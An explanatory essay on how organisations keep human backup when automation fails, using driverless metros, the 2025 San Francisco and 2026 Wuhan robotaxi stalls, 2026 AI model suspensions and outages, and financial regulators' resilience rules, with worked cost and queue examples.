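Suppose a metro line runs an average of 25 trains for 20 hours a day. That makes 182,500 hours of driving a year, so the line needs about 152 drivers if each spends 1,200 hours a year at the controls. After automation, the operator keeps four roving teams of two on duty whenever trains are running, which takes about 49 employees at the same 1,200 hours each. Cutting the other 103 jobs, at 60,000 euros each, saves about 6.2 million euros a year.

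The equipment costs much more on an old line, where the operator has to fit platform doors and new signalling around existing trains and stations. The example spreads the cost, 300 million to convert an old line or an extra 60 million on a new one, over thirty years without interest.

| Invented example (millions of euros a year) | Wages saved | Equipment | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converting an old line | 6.2 | 10.0 | −3.8 |
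| Building a new line for unattended trains | 6.2 | 2.0 | +4.2 |

On these numbers, conversion pays only if better service is worth at least 3.8 million a year. Slashdot's *TfL Abandons Plans For Driverless Tube Trains* (2024), a news summary, reports that Transport for London looked at converting two Underground lines and found that it would cost a great deal for very little benefit. Those trains would have kept an attendant, as on the city's Docklands Light Railway. London would have paid for much of the automation, saved less in wages than with unstaffed trains and remained exposed to strikes.

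### A power failure in the tunnel

Roving teams are weakest when a failure stops many trains at once, which can happen quickly. At line 14's peak interval of 85 seconds, a train that blocks the track for ten minutes holds up about seven behind it.

In Britain, an operator needs an evacuation plan with timings for every part of the line. The plan must be at least as effective as having staff on board, but the regulator does not specify a number of minutes or staff. How well a plan meets that test depends on how many trains need help.

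In a hypothetical breakdown, a power failure traps six trains between stations, each with 600 passengers. Controllers speak to the passengers within two minutes. The four roving teams need 10 minutes to reach the nearest stations, while controllers confirm that the current is off and that no other train can approach. Each team then takes 5 minutes to walk to its train and 25 minutes to lead the passengers to a platform. The last two trains have to wait until a team is free. If every train had a driver, all six evacuations could start after 10 minutes, once the track was safe.

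| Minutes until the last passenger reaches a platform | Roving teams | A driver on every train |
|---|---|---|
| One train trapped | 40 | 35 |
| Six trains trapped | 80 | 35 |

With one train, a driver saves five minutes, and a team of two might manage 600 people better than one person. With six trains, a driver saves 45 minutes for the last 1,200 passengers. Without a driver, some of them may force the doors during that time and walk into the tunnel, and staff then have to find them before anyone can restore the power.

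Two more teams would cut the longest wait from 80 to 40 minutes, but would require about 24 more employees and cost 1.5 million euros a year. If such a failure happened once a year, the cost would be about 1,200 euros for each passenger who got out sooner. No operator would pay this to shorten a wait that was merely tedious, though one might if the tunnel could fill with smoke. Training station staff to evacuate trains would be cheaper, because they are already on duty nearby.

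### Why the result may not transfer

Few automated systems work in surroundings as simple as a driverless metro's. Platform doors and fences keep people off the track, and the regulator wants unattended trains to stop running when staff know that someone is there. The designers also know the whole route in advance, including the distance from any point to the next station.

Recovery staff can also reach any part of Line 14 fairly soon, because it is 28 kilometres long, whereas a crewless cargo ship may be days from the nearest engineer. A stopped vehicle on open streets can block others, including any bringing help, as robotaxis did in San Francisco in December 2025.

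Before copying the metros, an organisation should therefore ask how soon a trained person could reach a failed unit and whether the unit could wait that long.

### Unions, operators and passengers

Unions object that driverless trains eliminate jobs and leave passengers without help in an emergency. A line that can run normally during a strike also benefits passengers but takes away much of the staff's bargaining power. The dispute in Lyon was about pay, not automation. Lyon Mag's *Grève du 5 novembre à Lyon* (2026) reported that the CGT union wanted 200 euros more a month.

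Operators mostly answer concerns about jobs with promises about the transition. *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, by RATP's subsidiary RATP Dev, recommends involving staff early and telling them what their future roles will be, and concedes that performance gains are fragile without their support. This advice is sensible but does not guarantee as many jobs as before. Operators have a better answer on safety, because platform doors protect passengers every day, whereas a driver's help in an evacuation is rarely needed.

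In a European survey of 519 people, Europe's Rail found strong support for automatic trains with staff on board and significantly less for those without. Respondents worried about safety, reliability, cyber attacks and the absence of staff. Familiarity may reduce some of these worries. RATP cites a 2024 survey in which 96.5% of line 14's passengers were satisfied with its punctuality, but that figure doesn't measure how safe they felt.

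Some metro lines can run unattended but still carry attendants. Passengers have someone to turn to on most days, and the trains can still run if the attendants strike, but the operator gives up much of the saving in wages.

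## Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

A robotaxi is a self-driving taxi with nobody at the wheel. Like a driverless metro train, it can stop within seconds, but it may stop in a junction and block an ambulance. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, robotaxis sent far more requests than usual to a small remote staff, and some stood in the road until they received a response.

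The cars belonged to Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo had about 1,000 of them in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). It had replaced the driver in each car with a backup crew shared by the whole fleet.

### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote-assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one agent for every 43 cars. The fleet drove more than 4 million miles a week. At an assumed average of 15 miles an hour, about 1,600 cars were moving at any moment, or 23 per agent.

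If each employee works 1,700 hours a year, Waymo needs about 360 agents to keep 70 on duty around the clock. Putting a driver in every moving car would take more than 8,000 drivers. The saving on drivers is very large, though Waymo doesn't keep all of it because it also pays mechanics, depot workers and roadside crews.

Waymo described the agents' work in a letter to Senator Edward Markey, whose office published it with other companies' replies. When a situation is unclear, a car sends a request, and an available agent with the right training answers it, usually within seconds, before moving on to a request from another car. The agent might confirm that a passenger has got out or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car can reject the advice. Agents do not watch the cars and cannot steer or brake them.

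A more senior Waymo team in the United States deals with crashes, police and tow trucks. Its only tool for moving a car can prompt a stopped vehicle to drive at 2 miles an hour onto the shoulder of a fast road. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used it outside training. Tesla gives its remote staff more control. As a last resort, they can take over a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour.

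About half of Waymo's agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in two cities in the Philippines, so a power cut in San Francisco would not turn off their screens. If one centre fails, another takes over its work.

Remote advice can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Markey's office, cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information. The office asked seven companies how often their staff intervene, and all seven refused to say. Waymo said that its cars need less help per mile than they used to and resolve most of their questions before an agent replies. Those are reasons to keep a small staff for normal operations, but they don't show how many cars might need help at once when something goes wrong.

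### What happened on 20 December

A fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, Fortune reported. Traffic signals began to go dark around noon. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from a human agent before going.

Waymo (2026) gave its account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the two state agencies that regulate robotaxis. For the first few hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 3 p.m. Waymo started calling some of them back because its own facilities were losing power. At about 5 p.m. requests from the cars rose well above normal and the agents fell behind. Some cars stayed at dark junctions until they got an answer. Mission Local (2025) described groups of two to five stalled at corners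 across the city.

At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and told its cars to park or return to their depots. At 8:24 p.m. the chief executive replied that every location Lurie had reported was clear. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

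Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blacked-out area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Several accounts, including one from the city's transport authority, misreported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice the number of Waymo cars in the area.

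The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). There were at most 23 long stops at dark signals for every 100 crossings. That figure assumes every long stop happened at a dark signal, and Waymo says that some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The cars could evidently handle dark junctions, but most of those that stopped needed an answer from a person, and too few people were able to give one.

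### Blocked emergency vehicles

City supervisors held a hearing on the blackout on 2 March 2026. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of the hearing (SFCTA), at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

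KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times that day and waited up to 53 minutes for an answer. The same surge had overwhelmed the hotline, which was itself part of the backup arrangements. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars, and that police or firefighters had moved two more by hand (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026).

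Waymo didn't cause the blackout, and traffic would have been bad even without robotaxis. Police had to direct traffic at some junctions, and officials told residents to stay at home. But a human driver blocking a fire engine can usually see it and move, whereas a robotaxi waiting for an answer from Waymo may stay where it is, and a firefighter who wants it moved has to phone the company.

### Why the cars kept waiting

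Experts at first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, and CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* still gave that explanation after the hearing. Local gaps in coverage may have contributed, but Waymo could hardly have received a surge of requests from its cars if most of them had been disconnected.

A complete loss of contact might have left fewer cars in the junctions. Waymo told Markey that a car that loses its link to the agents can drive on and find a suitable place to pull over. Cars with a working link apparently waited for a slow agent instead. If that is right, Waymo had planned for its backup crew being available or out of contact, but not for a crew that was still in contact and responding half an hour late.

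Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, attributed Waymo's problems in the blackout to an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. Waymo's explanation largely supports him. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had few cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. As the fleet grew, each blackout could produce more requests, but Waymo did not change the procedure.

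In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggested that the way companies manage requests can make delays worse. Some robotaxis blocked other robotaxis that evening. If five cars are in a line and an agent answers the fourth car's request first, nothing moves. Agents need to find the car at the front, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case.

Smith also objects to calling a halt in a traffic lane a safe stop. Under SAE's classification, a level 4 car can reach a safe state without human help, while a level 3 car may need a person to take over. He says a car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not arguably belongs at level 3. A stop on a street has to be safe for the people behind the car as well as those inside it.

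### How a queue builds up

A shared crew can fall behind quickly. In an invented example, 20 agents each handle 120 requests an hour, or 2,400 in all. A fleet of 1,000 cars normally sends 1,000 requests an hour, so the agents are busy less than half the time, and a manager might reasonably think there are too many of them. In a blackout the fleet sends 6,000 requests an hour, and the backlog grows by 3,600 an hour. After 30 minutes, 1,800 requests are waiting, and a new one waits 45 minutes for an agent.

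That calculation assumes that waiting cars keep sending requests. In practice, a stalled car may not ask anything new until it has moved on and reached another dark signal, which slows the growth of the queue. Suppose each moving car sends six requests an hour and a waiting car sends none. If *w* cars are waiting, the queue stops growing when

$$6 \times (1{,}000 - w) = 2{,}400,$$

which gives *w* = 600. A new request now waits only 15 minutes, but 600 of the 1,000 cars are standing still. The queue is shorter because most of the fleet is blocking the road.

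The queue also forms fast, with about 380 cars waiting after ten minutes and about 570 after half an hour. An agent called at home who takes half an hour to log in would start when the queue was almost at its longest. The same calculation applies to a shore centre for crewless ships.

### Comparing the remedies

The table applies several remedies to the invented fleet, using the version in which waiting cars send no new requests.

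| Invented example, once the queue stops growing | Cars waiting | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 agents, no other change | 600 of 1,000 | 15 minutes |
| 40 agents | 200 of 1,000 | 2.5 minutes |
| Half as many requests per car | 200 of 1,000 | 5 minutes |
| 400 cars parked before the surge | 200 of 600 | 5 minutes |
| Half the requests and 400 cars parked | None for long | Seconds |

Doubling the agents works for any kind of surge, but it is expensive. Keeping twenty more people on duty around the clock takes about 103 more employees, which would cost 6.2 million dollars a year at 60,000 dollars each. If each car makes 19 trips a day, roughly Waymo's average, at an invented fare of 20 dollars, a full day's suspension costs the company about 380,000 dollars in fares. The extra agents would have to prevent about 16 such days a year to cover their cost. This comparison leaves out the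 delayed ambulance because the company doesn't pay for that delay.

Reducing the requests costs much less, since the company changes the software once for the whole fleet, but it also removes a second check that somebody once thought necessary. If an agent would have stopped one car in every 10,000 from driving into a junction at the wrong moment, cars that no longer send requests will make that mistake. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that less human involvement would make the cars safer. He may be right about dark signals, given the 7,000 crossings, but a software change helps only in situations that engineers have foreseen.

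Parking cars early works whatever the cause and needs no extra staff. Amazon's Zoox, another American robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of available cars if necessary. Choosing when to park the cars is difficult. Suspending the service at noon on 20 December would have deprived passengers of about five hours of rides while the cars were coping well, on a day when the city's trains were also running a reduced service. Waiting until 5:55 p.m. was too late. A rule to start parking empty cars once remote staff took more than, say, two minutes to answer would probably have taken effect soon after 5 p.m., although cars on their way to a depot would still have had to cross dark junctions.

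Field crews are too slow to clear a queue of this size. If a crew takes 20 minutes per car, ten crews move 30 cars an hour and would need 20 hours for 600. They are useful for the few cars that stay stuck even after their requests are answered. At 30 cars an hour, ten crews could have handled San Francisco's 60 or so retrievals in about two hours, without help from firefighters.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, wants the law to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Given the figures above, a company might not provide enough backup voluntarily. But those figures don't justify requiring a driver in every car. Waymo told Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing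 serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. If the company's own figure is even roughly right, drivers in every car would cause more harm on ordinary days than they would prevent in a rare blackout.

### What changed in 2026

By the end of January, Waymo had set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company could also mark a region as blacked out so that cars there would send requests less often. At the March hearing, Waymo's director of product management said that in a regional power cut the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

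Waymo also said it had improved staffing for major incidents and given more training to the people who answer its emergency hotline, but it did not say how many staff it had added. The city's fire and emergency departments wanted their "avoid the area" notices to go directly into Waymo's software, but Waymo's representative could not commit to that at the hearing. The company also would not tell supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic.

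A California law passed in 2024 set a firmer standard, requiring robotaxi companies from 1 July 2026 to staff a hotline on which emergency services could reach a person within 30 seconds. To meet that standard on a bad night, a company needs enough staff for the busiest hour, or at least people it can quickly move from other work.

Three days after that deadline, Waymo cars stalled again. More than 30 became stuck in the only parking area for the city's Fourth of July fireworks, and others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped shuttle buses. The cause was crowds and heavy traffic, so a fix for dark signals would not have helped. Lurie then asked the state to make companies prove they can cope with large events before they deploy their cars, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). He has little power to set such a rule himself, because the state regulates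 robotaxis.

Senator Edward J. Markey called on the federal road-safety regulator to investigate remote assistance and said he was working on a bill to restrict it, according to his office.

California's toughest step against Waymo in 2026 came in November, when the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its cars from freeways after several had driven through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). The ban lasts until Waymo corrects the problems. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company then paused freeway driving nationwide. During the December 2025 blackout, Waymo's cars had waited too long for permission to proceed, but in the construction zones they drove on where they should not have. A company that makes its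 cars request permission less often also has to watch for this second error.

### The stop in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. and sent officers to the cars along with Apollo Go staff, according to Caixin Global (2026). Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that more than 100 cars had stopped and some passengers were stuck for up to two hours.

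Some of the cars stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to get out. Police said nobody was hurt, although videos appeared to show other vehicles hitting stopped cars.

Police blamed a suspected "system failure" and were still investigating the next day. EVMagz (2026) reports that industry insiders told a Chinese news outlet the cars may have halted as a built-in safety response. The evidence is weak, but if the insiders are right, the designers treated stopping in the lane as the safe option even on a ring road.

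A larger remote staff might have helped in San Francisco, where the cars could still drive once they had an answer. It would have helped much less in Wuhan if the driving system had failed, because an agent who only gives advice can't move a car that is unable to act on it. Someone would then have to go to each vehicle, and ten crews taking 20 minutes per car would need more than three hours to clear 100 cars, even without traffic.

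The Chinese government responded more broadly than California had. It suspended new permits for level 4 vehicles, stopped companies from expanding their fleets or starting new tests, and told local authorities to tighten their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The suspension also covered Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide, whose cars had not stopped. A robotaxi company that saves money on its backup crew may therefore harm its rivals as well as the people stuck behind its cars.

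## AI models that became unavailable in 2026

Waymo writes the software that drives its cars, so after the blackout its engineers could change how the cars behave at junctions where the traffic lights are out. A bank that rents an AI model from a supplier can't repair the model and may never learn why it stopped working. In June 2026 a government order took two of the newest models out of use for almost three weeks, and in September services from three suppliers failed on the same morning.

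### The suspension in June

The American AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

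The order reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) describes a script he wrote to send Fable 5 a request about once a minute. His access ended at 9:59 p.m., with an error message that included an instruction to use Claude Opus 4.8, an older model from the same supplier that stayed available. For a simple script, he only had to change the model name to switch.

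A business with Fable 5 built into its products had more to do. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised customers to find every tool that might call the model, since some software adopts the latest version automatically. It also advised them to check, before switching, whether promises to clients, limits on the use of data or industry rules required a review. A bank that needs two weeks to approve a replacement would have gone without a model for most of the suspension, even though the replacement was working throughout.

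Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, reportedly about 100, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models came back on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Customers who used them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services waited longer.

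The restored Fable 5 had a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding, and the system passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Customers who had tested Fable 5 in its first three days therefore had good reason to test it again.

When Fable 5 became unavailable in June, it had been on sale for only three days, so hardly anyone could have reorganised their work around it, and the tools people had used the week before were still available. Federal agencies had faced a wider loss in February, when President Trump ordered them to stop using any of Anthropic's models after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). They could not switch to an older Claude model, so they needed another supplier or people to do the work.

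### The outages of 3 September

Outages at AI suppliers are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to fail at once. ChatGPT belongs to OpenAI and Grok to SpaceXAI, which many reports still call xAI. The companies supplied most of the times and causes below, as reported in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*.

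| Supplier | Trouble began (Pacific Time) | Marked resolved | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | By 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An infrastructure issue |
| SpaceXAI | About 6:30 a.m. | 10:05 a.m. | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis |
| OpenAI | 7:43 a.m. | 9:55 a.m. | A routing error, fixed at about 8:17 a.m.; more errors followed |

The end times are less certain than the start times. OpenAI's 9:55 end time comes from Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026), while ITPro gives 9:15. Based on the times in the table, all three companies may have had problems at the same time for about an hour and a half.

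SpaceXAI apologised to Grok's users and to its "compute partners", but did not name the partners or say what had gone wrong in Memphis. Anthropic is an obvious candidate because it agreed in the spring to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre, and its problems began within minutes of Grok's. Some Claude models also recovered earlier than others, which would fit the loss of one data centre out of several. This evidence does not prove a connection, and Anthropic had not confirmed one.

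The link to OpenAI is weaker still. Some people suggested that users who had lost Claude and Grok overloaded ChatGPT by switching to it. The order of events is consistent with this, but OpenAI blamed a routing error and did not say what caused the error. Some also suspected early on that a shared cloud or network company was responsible, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud outage that day, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, told ITPro that its services were working normally.

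Few business customers have described in public what they did that morning. Cursor, a coding tool that uses models from several suppliers, did report trouble, which it blamed on the problems at Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports As ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini Crashed*. Having several suppliers evidently did not spare Cursor's users the disruption, though they could still write code by hand, wait, or try a model that was working.

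Older Claude models were also a worse fallback than in June. Opus 4.8, the model Willison's error message had recommended, was one of the last two to recover, according to Republic World's *Global AI Blackout*.

OpenAI may have been a usable fallback for some customers but not others, depending on how they reached it. Reports of its outage list parts of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, but not the API, the connection through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. If the API kept working, companies whose software could switch to it had a second supplier all morning. Employees who switched from Claude to ChatGPT may have found that it wasn't working either.

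In September, the simplest fallback was to wait, which was good enough for work that could be delayed a few hours. Waiting would have been useless for most purposes during the 19-day suspension in June, but Opus 4.8 was available then.

### What outages cost in output

Economists have used the loss of ChatGPT as a natural experiment. Users do not choose when they lose access, so a sudden change in their output at that point is probably due to losing the tool.

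Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* describes a study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao of Singapore Management University, who identified eight major ChatGPT outages during American trading hours between February and August 2023. The outages lasted from 18 minutes to four hours, and share trading fell by about 10% of its average volume. Trading declined markedly only after about 30 minutes, which suggests that investors used ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. The decline was sharper for companies that had released news that day, and larger among institutions than among private investors.

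In *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, Xiaoxue He measured private investors' trading in five-minute intervals. During AI outages, their trading volume fell by 5.6% and the number of trades by 6.3%. A placebo test found no significant effect, which makes coincidence less likely. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (2025) used the same kind of outage to test whether AI explained why hedge funds that had adopted it earned 3–5% a year more than other funds, after adjustment for market conditions.

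The 10% fall is an average over everyone, including people who never used ChatGPT. If its users accounted for a fifth of trading, they would have had to cut their own trading by half. A firm that relies on AI for most of a task could therefore lose far more than these averages. The outage may also have delayed some of the missing trades until later in the day rather than prevented them.

Programmers in Italy lost ChatGPT for longer when the country banned it in the spring of 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) tracked Italian users of GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Their output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then returned to normal, so each programmer lost at most about one day's work. The researchers suspected that many had spent those two days finding ways around the ban, so the recovery does not show that programmers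 had learned to work without AI.

Later work on the same ban gives different answers. *Beyond Code* (2025) put the loss of code productivity at 6.4%, and describes an earlier study that found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of output, although users closed fewer reported problems. In that study, less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports the same finding from Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024). These estimates are too far apart for a manager to put one in a budget, and they come from a time when far less work depended on AI. (Whether programmers lose skill by using AI is a separate question, which a short outage can't answer.)

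### Two employers that changed course

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known example of an employer that replaced staff with AI and then wanted people back. According to Gizmodo, its headcount fell from 3,800 to 2,000, which chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski attributed to staff leaving rather than layoffs. The company claimed its chatbot did the work of 700 customer service agents.

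In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had given cost too much weight and that this had led to "lower quality". PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that the company, after pausing hiring for more than a year, was testing a small group of remote workers. No outage had prompted the change. Klarna still had a few thousand outsourced agents, so its customers had never depended on the chatbot alone. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Klarna would hire freelance agents but still not replace other employees who left.

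Commonwealth Bank of Australia changed course much sooner, in August 2025, a month after announcing that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because it had introduced an AI system to answer calls, Information Age reports. The bank admitted that it had not properly considered all the business needs and that the roles were not redundant. According to the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, calls were increasing, and the bank had offered staff overtime and told team leaders to answer phones. The union's account is partisan because it was in dispute with the bank, but the bank's admission supports the main point that the jobs were still needed.

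Neither case shows how long it takes to rebuild a lost team, because Klarna had kept its outsourced agents and was only starting a pilot, and the bank cancelled its cut about a month after announcing it. The bank's case does show that an early reversal can be easy, because the people who know the job are still available. The US Navy waited longer and was still short of sailors more than a decade after it started restoring crews.

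Even quick hiring would come too late for an AI outage, so a company's backup crew is effectively the people available on the first day. If the company needs six weeks to recruit customer service agents and another six to train them, the new agents start work after about three months. The June suspension lasted 19 days, and the September outages lasted less than four hours.

### What financial regulators require

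Banks and insurers have stricter duties than most companies to keep services running. Shelby (2026), a computer scientist at Oxford, explains in *The AI Resilience Gap* how these duties apply to AI. He cites a 2024 survey by British regulators in which about three quarters of financial firms already used AI.

In the UK, a firm must identify its important business services, such as payments, and set an impact tolerance for each. It must then map everything each service depends on, including any AI model, and show that it can stay within the tolerance in "severe but plausible" conditions. A bank may therefore lose its AI supplier for a week without breaching its tolerance, provided customers can still make payments. If payments stop for longer than the tolerance allows, the bank can't use the supplier's failure as an excuse.

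The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. Its requirements centre on the technology rather than the service. An AI system that supports a financial service counts as information technology, so the firm must test the system's resilience, report serious incidents and manage the risk from the system's supplier. According to Shelby, both sets of rules leave the firm to choose between another model, a simpler program and people.

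Regulators can also supervise suppliers directly. The British Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure would threaten the financial system, and DORA has a similar arrangement for critical technology suppliers. In July 2026 Shelby still described the designation of large AI and cloud companies in Britain as something commentators expected. Direct supervision should make a supplier less likely to fail, but a bank still needs a plan in case one does.

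A tolerance measured in hours of disruption also does not cover silent failures like that of the Dutch tax authority's model. Shelby gives the example of a credit-scoring model that becomes less accurate as the bank enters a new market. Like Gan and Gan, he recommends testing the outputs regularly. He also wants firms to decide in advance how many errors count as a failure.

### Shelby's test of a fallback

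Firms often name human oversight as their protection against AI failure. Shelby objects that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". The people have to be on the payroll, still able to do the work without AI, and practised enough to do it when called. He calls the fallback fictional if the firm has ended the manual process or let it decline.

He sorts AI systems by how much an important service depends on them and by what could replace them. A system is *substitutable* if the firm could adopt another model within a reasonable time, *degradable* if the service could carry on in a reduced form or by hand, and *irreducible* if nothing could take over. Critical systems with no replacement form his most dangerous tier. That tier includes critical systems whose fallback exists only in the firm's records.

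One of his examples is a financial firm where an AI assistant answers customers' first questions and contact centre staff take over if it fails, which makes the system degradable. But the better the assistant works, the more tempting it is to shrink the contact centre. If the firm cuts so many staff that the rest can't handle the load, the risk grows even though the software hasn't changed.

Suppose customers send 1,000 queries an hour, of which an AI assistant answers 700 and 30 human agents answer the rest, at ten an hour each. If the assistant failed for three and a half hours, the length of the Grok outage, 2,450 customers would be left waiting. Full cover would take 70 more agents, who would have nothing to do on most days.

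The firm may not need full cover. If 300 of the queries are urgent, such as stolen cards and blocked payments, the 30 agents can answer those while everyone else waits. This works as long as the firm can identify the urgent queries, but in many contact centres the assistant would also sort them, so the firm needs a simple menu or a separate phone number that works without AI. If managers later cut the team to 15, half the urgent queries will go unanswered in the next outage, although service on ordinary days might look the same if the assistant takes over the agents' routine questions.

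An exercise would reveal this with little disruption. Switching the assistant off for two hours every three months would affect 5,600 of the queries it normally answers in a year, or about 0.15% of all queries if the centre is open ten hours a day. The exercise should take place at a busy time, because 30 agents who cope on a quiet Sunday may not do so on a Monday morning.

Shelby argues from principle and uses stylised cases. He doesn't count the firms with fictional fallbacks, and his tiers depend on judgment rather than measurement. But his three conditions are hard to dispute, since readiness is close to zero if any of them fails completely.

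Shelby puts critical systems that another model could replace in the same tier as those that people could take over. This is a weakness because the two fallbacks can fail in different circumstances. On 3 September, a firm that had planned to switch from Claude to Grok would have found both disrupted. Shelby recommends a separate check for dependence on the same supplier, but the firm would also have to know whose data centres its suppliers rent.

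### A second supplier instead of people

One reply to Shelby is that a contract with a second AI supplier costs less than a team of trained people and can cover the full volume of work, which a small team can't. This is right for many failures. OpenAI's status page describes an outage in which a faulty configuration update stopped an internal service from retrieving data. OpenAI fixed it the same morning. The fault was in OpenAI's own systems, so a customer with a tested second supplier could have carried on using a competitor's model.

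A backup model has to be tested. In ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, Johnny Yu of the research firm IDC says that, as far as he knows, a customer can't move login details or a conversation in progress to another model. Instructions written for one model may also work badly with another. Before an outage, the customer needs approved contracts, tested instructions and software that can switch models.

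A second supplier is less useful when some failures affect both suppliers. Suppose each supplier is unavailable for 40 hours a year, the firm loses 10,000 for every hour without a model, and the second supplier costs 100,000 a year, including tests.

| Outage hours that affect both suppliers | Hours a year without any model | Loss prevented by the second supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Only those that coincide by chance | 0.2 | 398,000 |
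| 10% | 4 | 360,000 |
| 50% | 20 | 200,000 |
| 80% | 32 | 80,000 |

The second supplier pays for itself until the two suppliers share 75% of their outage hours, so common causes seldom make it a bad purchase. But the firm might assume that the outages are independent, expect about 11 minutes a year without a model, and send its agents home. If 10% of the outage hours overlapped, it would have no model for four hours a year, more than twenty times as long. If those hours all fell on one morning, they would breach an impact tolerance of two hours.

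The remaining four hours cost this firm 40,000 a year, roughly one employee's salary, so it would not keep a large team just to cover them. A firm that lost a million an hour would still lose 4 million a year after paying for the second supplier, so it could afford to keep quite a few people.

Two AI companies can share a network provider as well as a data centre, and a fault at that provider can leave their customers without either company's models. OpenAI (2026) traced an outage of almost seven hours on 23 July to failed network maintenance at a company that provides its infrastructure. After the first recovery, that company's automatic protection against attacks caused a second wave of disruption. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study of office workers who went four days without language models, mentions that a fault at Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT and many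 other services in November 2025.

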